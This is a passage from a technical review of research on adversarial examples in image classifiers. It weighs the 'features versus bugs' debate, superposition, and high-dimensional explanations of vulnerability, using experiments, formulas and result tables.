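In August 2019 the online journal Distill published several comments on the features paper, with replies from its authors. In the most direct challenge, Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made adversarial examples that carried no useful features. Nakkiran trained ten extra networks and attacked the target network f by minimising

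L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y).

The first term pushes f towards the wrong class t, while the second keeps the ten other networks fᵢ on the true class y. A pattern that really indicates class t would affect all the networks, so the attack has to find changes that affect only f.

The table compares this attack with ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last two columns repeat the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule.

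| Attack | Fools the target | Fools a newly trained network | New network gives the true label | New network gives the label from the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Some adversarial examples do not transfer between networks, and a new network trained on them learns nothing about the true classes. Even with ordinary PGD, Nakkiran's network learned more from the visible animals than from the hidden patterns, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues had found. Whether a network learns more from the animals or the patterns evidently depends on the attack and the training settings.

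Nakkiran also built a problem with no fragile patterns. The pictures were all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and some of the labels were wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But after a network trained on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted nearly every wrong label, a change of 0.01 fooled it on almost every test picture. Stopping after one pass through the data produced a robust network, so memorising the wrong labels caused the weakness.

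Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted these results in *Discussion and Author Responses*. They said their claim was that fixing bugs will not be enough while useful non-robust features exist, and that they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs or that the data set is the only cause. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples support their account of transfer, since removing the transfer also removed what a new network could learn.

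### Leaks, definitions and mislabelled frogs

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found a flaw in the version of the experiment with random wrong labels. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by 0.1. Random relabelling removes the feature's connection with the labels, but an attack towards "cat" then adds 0.1 to every picture labelled "cat", including pictures of dogs. A new network could learn from that small, consistent difference, even though the feature is robust. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, and said that this was a main reason for including the fixed rule. Under that rule, the feature still clearly indicates the original class and a change of 0.1 cannot reverse it, so the 43.7% result is much better evidence than the 63.3% from random labels.

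The definition also has a problem. Goh (2019) showed in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* that adding a useless, fragile signal to a useful, robust one produces a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. Nakkiran called the definition vacuous for a similar reason, since every data set has non-robust features under it. Engstrom and colleagues conceded this gap in the definition but replied that such mixtures could not explain their result. They argued that an attack would reverse only the useless part, and a new network trained on wrong labels assigned by a fixed rule would then learn to associate the useful part with the wrong class. The experiment is thus stronger evidence than the formal definition suggests.

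Eric Wallace suggested that the original network's mistakes transferred what it had learned to the new network, as in distillation. Networks can learn from wrong labels even without an attack. For example, if a moderately accurate network labels a horse on grass a "frog", a new network trained on such labels may learn that green backgrounds indicate frogs, which is often true. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this restated their own hypothesis, because the original network can transfer only what it has learned, and this helps with new pictures only if it is a real pattern in the data. That seems right, so the disagreement is mostly about terminology.

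### Features that only label prediction uses

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are useful for anything besides predicting labels. They built robust and non-robust data sets by the matching method and trained networks on them with four objectives:

- supervised learning, which predicts the label;
- contrastive learning, which brings together the encodings of altered copies of the same picture;
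- masked-image modelling, which fills in hidden patches;
- diffusion, which removes noise.

They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal values and divided its accuracy by the accuracy of the same method on ordinary pictures. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the ratio for the non-robust data was 0.645 with supervised learning but only 0.141 with diffusion and 0.074 with contrastive learning. For the robust data, the ratios were 0.880, 0.861 and 0.775.

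Adversarial examples behaved in the same way, transferring well between different network designs that had all learned from labels, but poorly between training objectives, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. The relabelling result still stands, because Ilyas and colleagues defined usefulness as predicting the label, and the patterns do that. But the finding weakens the suggestion that these patterns are as much a part of the photographs as ears and tails. It also narrows the account of transfer, since training on the same photographs is not enough for adversarial examples to transfer well if the networks learn in different ways.

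Li and colleagues were also sceptical of the robust data set. A network trained with labels on a version of it kept 14.35% accuracy under PGD at 4/255 and 12.37% under AutoAttack, while training with contrastive learning gave a robust accuracy of 0.23%. They took this as evidence that part of the vulnerability lies in the models rather than the data.

### How many attacks use features

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the main experiments and then estimated how often attacks use features of the data. Their version of the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule gave 33.4% accuracy, lower than the original 43.7% but far above chance.

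To classify an attack, Crawford and colleagues ran the original and attacked pictures through four other networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. The score is the change in the four networks' average output, divided by the typical difference in output between ordinary pictures of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the attack also changes how the other networks classify the picture. If the score is near 0, the attack exploits something peculiar to its target, which the researchers call a bug. For successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks, the table gives the percentage that scored below 0.1.

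| Budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

On an ordinary network, most of the smallest successful attacks are bugs, but almost none of those at the usual budget of 8/255 are. Sharpness-aware training, which keeps the loss low when the weights shift slightly, removes many of the bugs but does not make the features more robust. The average change needed to manipulate a feature stayed at 0.013 per colour value, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training.

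The score is based on the assumption that any change that transfers must involve features, so it cannot also be evidence that features explain transfer. Crawford and colleagues did check it another way, by applying the random crops, rotations and colour shifts used in training to attacked pictures. Afterwards, 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples kept the wrong label, while 85.7% of examples made by Nakkiran's method went back to the correct one.

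They also offer a different explanation for the weakness of the robust data set. An ordinary network trained on their version reached 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training reached 61.6%. If bugs had caused the gap, most of the successful attacks at 8/255 should have scored near zero, but only 9.6% scored below 0.1. The network had apparently gone back to using non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues argue that robust features partly consist of non-robust ones, so a data set cannot force a network to use the robust combination. On this view, the failure shows only that nobody can transfer robust features to a new network through the training images alone, not that those features are insufficient, as Li and colleagues had suggested.

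### Which claims survive

The central claim has held up well. Three teams have now trained networks on attacked pictures with the fixed wrong labels and found that these networks recognise ordinary images much better than chance. The attacks that researchers normally use therefore exploit patterns that predict the label. Some adversarial examples are still bugs, as the original researchers acknowledged within months, although the paper's title can be read to mean that none are.

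The claim that ordinary training on suitable data can produce a robust network holds only for small perturbations. The trade-off between accuracy and robustness has been proven for the toy model but not for photographs, although adversarially trained networks are less accurate on unperturbed images in practice.

The account of transfer fits the evidence best when the networks were trained with the same objective. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer a rival account that attributes the relabelling result to overlap between useful features inside the network. The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues cannot rule this out, because they show that the attacker's changes carry information about the wrong class but not how the network stores that information.

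## Tests of two geometric explanations, superposition and dimension

The overlap that Gorton and Lewis blame comes from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Another explanation, from 2026, is that the set of pictures a network confidently puts in a class spreads over an enormous number of dimensions. Researchers have tested predictions from both explanations, though some of the tests are weaker than they look.

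### Three features in two dimensions

A layer with m neurons outputs m numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in m dimensions. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often assume that each feature, such as fur or a wheel, has its own direction in this space. Up to m features can have directions at right angles to one another, but with more than m, some directions must overlap. Features with overlapping directions rarely interfere, because most features are absent from any one picture.

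An attacker can make them interfere. The following example adapts one from *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026). A network stores evidence for three classes in two dimensions, using the directions

cat = (1, 0), dog = (0, 1), ship = (−0.71, 0.71).

An input contains 0.65 of cat, 0.40 of dog and no ship, so the network stores it as the point (0.65, 0.40). The network computes the evidence for a class by projecting this point onto that class's direction, which gives 0.65 for cat and 0.40 for dog.

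Suppose the attacker can change each amount by 0.1, and lowers cat to 0.55 while raising dog to 0.50 and ship to 0.10. The input still contains more cat than dog, but the ship evidence moves the stored point by (−0.07, 0.07). The network therefore reads 0.48 for cat and 0.57 for dog, and wrongly answers dog.

If the ship direction were (0.71, 0.71), adding some of it would raise both readings equally and the attack would fail. So the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number. In a large network, many slight overlaps can add up, much as small pixel changes do in a linear score. If 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.05, raising each by 0.1 raises the target's reading by 0.5.

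### Cause and effect in toy models

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in tiny networks that compress a list of features x into fewer numbers and then try to restore it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each column of W is one feature's direction. When most features are present in every input, the network gives the most important ones a dimension each and drops the rest. When features are usually absent, it represents more features than it has dimensions, for example by placing five at the corners of a pentagon in two dimensions. A slightly negative b then removes small amounts of interference.

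Elhage and colleagues attacked these networks with changes a tenth as long as the average input, and measured how much worse the networks became at restoring the inputs. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. Their first, gradient-based attacks had trouble with the sparsest inputs because of gradient masking, so the team calculated the best attack on each feature directly. They declined to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

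Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions, and varied how often each feature was present. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, apart from a dip where pairs of features pointed in opposite directions. They then tested whether making a network more robust reduces superposition. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension, and in one comparison the ordinary network's features overlapped about twice as much as the robust network's. Elhage and colleagues had also reduced superposition with adversarial training, but they could eliminate it only with attack vectors 80% as long as the input vector.

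This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed one thing and observed the effect on the other, but it has two weaknesses. First, making features rarer also changes the inputs used to measure vulnerability, although Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect, because it leaves fewer active neurons for an attacker to exploit. Second, the networks reconstruct lists of numbers rather than classify inputs, so an attack on them never produces a wrong label.

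Stevinson and colleagues built a toy classifier in which each input lists the evidence for k classes. The true class is the one with the most evidence, so the researchers can recompute it after an attack. A linear network has to pass this evidence through m numbers. The table gives robust accuracy at an attack budget of 0.2.

| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with m = 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
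| Network with m = 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

With one class per dimension, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the true class. The number of classes does not explain the decline either, since eight classes in two dimensions gave 11.1% and ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2%.

Stevinson and colleagues also derived the best attack from class j to class k,

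δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j),

where Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input and w_k is the direction along which the network reads class k. The changes that PGD found had a cosine of 0.92 to 0.97 with this formula. That is less impressive than it sounds. In a linear network, the formula is simply the gradient of the difference between two class scores, and PGD follows gradients, so they would agree with or without superposition.

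Stevinson and colleagues' results on transfer are more informative. They trained networks from different random starting weights on three kinds of data. When the evidence for each class was independent, the arrangement of directions differed between networks, and 5% of attacks made on one network worked on another. When certain pairs of classes tended to appear together, 33% of attacks transferred. When a single circular pattern determined which classes appeared together, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% of attacks transferred. Rotating all the directions together leaves their overlaps unchanged, so networks with the same arrangement share the same best attack.

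This offers a mechanism for the transfer that Szegedy and colleagues discovered in 2013. It could also explain why Li and colleagues found poor transfer between networks with different training objectives, if those objectives lead to different arrangements.

### Superposition in image networks

Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a full-sized image network, so Gorton and Lewis estimated it indirectly in four ResNet18 networks that others had trained on ImageNet. One was trained normally and three were trained against attacks of increasing size. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a layer's output from a few features at a time. Overlapping features should make the output harder to rebuild. For a given number of active features, more robust networks had lower rebuilding error.

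PGD also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while FGSM raised it only to 128. This fits the superposition explanation, because an attack that exploits overlap should activate many features, but unusual pictures might activate more features for other reasons.

Gorton and Lewis could think of no change to a network other than reduced feature overlap that would lower the rebuilding error, but adversarial training might also lower it by making a layer's output vary in fewer directions. Such an output would be easier to rebuild however much the features overlap. Overlap can even increase as the number of directions falls. When Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the effective number of dimensions fell from 29 to 6 and the signs of interference grew stronger.

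Stevinson and colleagues also controlled overlap directly, though only at the end of the network. They inserted a narrow layer before the final scores of a vision transformer, a common type of image network, and trained the model on CIFAR-10's ten classes.

| Width of the narrow layer | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between class directions | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
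| Correlation between predicted and actual side effects of attacks | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Clean accuracy | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Accuracy under PGD at 2/255 | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

The side effects are changes in the scores of classes that the attack does not target. For example, an attack that makes the network classify a truck as a car also lowers the score for "horse" and raises the score for "ship". The overlaps predict this pattern well when the layer is narrow. Some of the match is unavoidable because the network computes all ten scores from the same two numbers, so changing two scores forces the others to change.

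The last row matters most for the superposition account. Cutting the overlap by four-fifths barely changed accuracy under attack. The attack made the network misclassify about 85% of the pictures it had originally classified correctly at width 10, slightly more than the 80% at width 2.

Accuracy on blurred and noisy pictures rose from 50.2% to 77.2% with the wider layer, so Stevinson and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability is not just due to a shortage of capacity. That is fair, but the same row is also evidence that overlap between classes in the last layer is not the main cause of vulnerability in these networks. The main cause might be overlap between features in earlier layers, which this experiment did not control. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

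The toy experiments show a causal link between superposition and robustness. The ResNet18 evidence only links adversarial training to an indirect measure of superposition, and the one direct intervention in an image network barely changed robustness.

### Whether clean neurons count against superposition

Late in 2026 several researchers questioned how common superposition is. Much of the original evidence for it came from neurons in early image networks that responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for such neurons in InceptionV1, one of these networks, and attributed them mostly to the network's architecture. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

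In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron in a language model contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also describe neurons as sparse and predictable in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay. Their co-author Lewis had argued for the superposition account a year earlier.

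In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) objected that the companion paper's sparsity figures came from a single model, and tested 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment, but a larger number of neurons.

The superposition account of adversarial examples could be right even if most neurons are clean, meaning that each appears to respond to a single feature. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, each output neuron restores one feature, and a negative bias removes most interference from other features on ordinary inputs. Such a neuron looks clean, but an attacker can still disturb it by changing many overlapping features at once, a combination that almost never occurs in ordinary data. A neuron's behaviour on ordinary inputs is therefore weak evidence about its behaviour under attack.

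The new findings weaken one argument for the superposition explanation. Adversarially trained networks are often easier to interpret, and Gorton and Lewis attribute this to reduced superposition. But if redesigned networks have equally clear neurons without adversarial training and are still easy to fool, then clear neurons do not make a network robust. Running AutoAttack on Cammarata's improved networks would be a simple way to test this.

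### When high dimension forces errors to be close

The other explanation came from theorems about high-dimensional space. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) considered inputs spread evenly over a sphere. In many dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to any equator. Suppose a classifier is wrong on only 0.1% of a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, and its errors form a single cap. The edge of the cap is about 3.09/√500, or 0.14, from the equator, and so about that far from a typical point, whereas two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart. A single cap is the best case, since any other arrangement of the errors would bring them closer to most points.

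Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for the cube of all possible pictures, with colour values from 0 to 1. If a network gives at least half of this cube a label other than "cat", then at most

U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

of cat pictures can be safe from ℓ2 changes of length ε. U is the highest density of cat pictures anywhere, relative to an even spread over the cube. With U = 1 and ε = 1, at most 0.7% are safe.

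But real cat pictures are far from evenly spread. If they used only half the range of each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 colour values, U would be at least 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵. The theorem would then guarantee nothing for changes shorter than about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random points in the cube, about 22.6.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) developed this objection in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. They proved that a robust classifier can exist only if the data is concentrated in a tiny part of the space, and that one does exist if the classes are concentrated strongly enough and stay apart. Natural images seem to be concentrated in this way, so the number of pixels does not make vulnerability inevitable. Like Yang and colleagues' argument from distances, this proof does not guarantee that training will find a robust classifier.

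### Confident pictures in almost every direction

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, published by Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli in March 2026, shifts attention from the pictures to the network. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible pictures to which it gives that class a probability above 90%. They sampled this set for each CIFAR-10 class as follows:

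1. Start from random noise, with every colour value drawn evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Follow the gradient that raises the probability of the class, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
3. Stop as soon as the probability passes 90%, and save the picture.
4. Repeat to build up a data set of a million pictures.

They then estimated the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio is

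(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance along one principal direction. Equal variance in three directions gives 3, while variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2. The other measure compares each picture's distance to its second-nearest neighbour with its distance to the nearest. The median ratio is 2^(1/d) in d dimensions, which is 1.41 for two dimensions and 1.035 for 20. This method underestimates high dimensions unless the sample is impossibly large, so the large values in the table are lower limits.

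| CIFAR-10 pictures of one class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures | About 10 | About 20 |
| Confident pictures, ordinary network | About 3,060 | At least 500 |
| Confident pictures, most robust networks | About 250 | About 150 |

Comparing 3,060 with 20 mixes the two measures, and comparing 3,060 with 10 is fairer. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 of a possible 150,528 for an ordinary ResNet-50, compared with about 20 for natural pictures. CLIP gave similar results with full-sized pictures, whether the target was "a photo of a bedroom" or a string of nonsense. All the samples looked like noise.

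Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment, because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. On their account, a network classifies exponentially more pictures as cats than people do, and these pictures fill so much of the space that every picture of a dog is close to one of them. A small change to a dog picture is therefore enough to make the network classify it as a cat.

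### The ellipsoid formula

To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues modelled the confident set as a filled d-dimensional ellipsoid at a random position in a D-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random point is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The difference between two random values from 0 to 1 has a variance of 1/6. Each direction in which the ellipsoid has no width therefore adds 1/6 to the squared distance, and the second term is the distance left in the other directions. For CIFAR-10, the first term is 509 when d = 20 and only 2 when d = 3,060. With radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

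The formula also shows that high dimension alone is not enough to bring a wrong class close. A full-dimensional ellipsoid with R = 1 is still at a squared distance of about 468, nearly as far as a thin one. Even the squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while an attack with a budget of 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by at most 1.74. The model explains why a wrong class gets closer, but not why it gets as close as it does in real networks.

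### The test on 18 networks

Salvatore and colleagues predicted that more robust networks would have lower-dimensional confident sets and that those sets would lie further from random pictures. Both predictions held in a test of 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, which had a wide range of robust accuracy and excluded any that masked their gradients. The average squared distance from noise to the confident set was close to zero for the least robust networks and about 600 for those whose confident sets had the lowest dimension. Distances from natural pictures followed the same pattern, as did the results of a smaller test on ImageNet.

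The samples also changed. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, samples from the deer, dog and horse classes were recognisable animals, although each had started as noise. The participation ratio was 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses. But in the most robust networks, the main directions in which samples varied matched those of natural pictures only slightly better than chance.

The correlation is clear, but the way the samples were made accounts for some of it. An ordinary network becomes confident after a very small change, so the saved pictures are still almost entirely the original noise. A million pictures of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10's size and about 131,000 at ImageNet's, very close to the values for ordinary networks. The figure of 3,060 therefore mainly reflects how close almost any noise picture is to one the network confidently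 labels "cat". This closeness is itself a kind of vulnerability to small changes, so it cannot also be an independent cause of that vulnerability. In a robust network the pictures have to change much more, which removes more of the original randomness and lowers the measured dimension.

The fixed threshold of 90% is also a problem because it selects much more extreme pictures from a robust network than from an ordinary one. Ordinary networks often give correctly classified test pictures a probability of at least 95%, while robust networks give them 60–70%. Dividing all of a network's logits by a positive constant would change which pictures pass the threshold, but it would not change any labels, and so would not change robust accuracy.

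Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks cannot become robust unless this dimension comes close to that of human concepts. This seems too strong, at least for moderate robustness, because one of their own networks had 43.21% robust accuracy even though its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs.

None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to lower the dimension, so adversarial training may lower it and improve robustness separately. To help settle this, researchers could train a robust network to label pure noise "cat" with high confidence, which should raise the measured dimension to about 3,000. Noise typically lies at a distance of at least 16 from a CIFAR-10 photograph, about nine times as far as an attack of 8/255 can reach, so robust accuracy on photographs need not change. If robust accuracy stayed the same, high dimension in this sense would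 not be what makes networks vulnerable.

### Where the two accounts differ

According to both explanations, the weakness comes from how networks represent images, and photographs themselves do not make it inevitable. Both also predict that adversarial training should change that representation. The evidence supports this prediction, though superposition has been measured only indirectly in real networks.

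The two explanations differ on the simplest case, a linear score that separates cats from dogs. The score represents one feature using 3,072 inputs, so it has no superposition, but small changes to many pixels can still change its classification. The dimension account explains this because the inputs that such a score classifies as "cat" with high confidence extend in every direction. The superposition account has to be combined with another explanation, such as local linearity.

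Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, which favours the superposition explanation over the dimension one. If training data determines how features overlap, separate networks should share many adversarial examples. The dimension explanation predicts that a wrong class lies close to every picture, but not that it lies in the same direction for two networks.

The toy classifier with one class per dimension shows that high dimension can also be harmless. Its confident sets extend in every direction, yet it has no adversarial examples, because the true classes extend just as far. This does not refute Salvatore and colleagues, whose claim is about a mismatch with human concepts. But the dimension of a network's confident set is informative only when compared with the dimension of the true class.

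An experiment to separate the two explanations would vary overlap and dimension independently. Researchers could train Stevinson and colleagues' image classifiers with narrow and wide final layers, and train half of each group to make low-confidence predictions on random noise. If dimension is the cause, robust accuracy should be higher in the networks trained on noise, provided that the training lowers their measured dimension. If overlap is the cause, robust accuracy should rise with the width of the final layer. Existing results are evidence against overlap in the final layer as the cause, so a decisive test of superposition would also have to control overlap in earlier layers, which nobody yet knows how to do.
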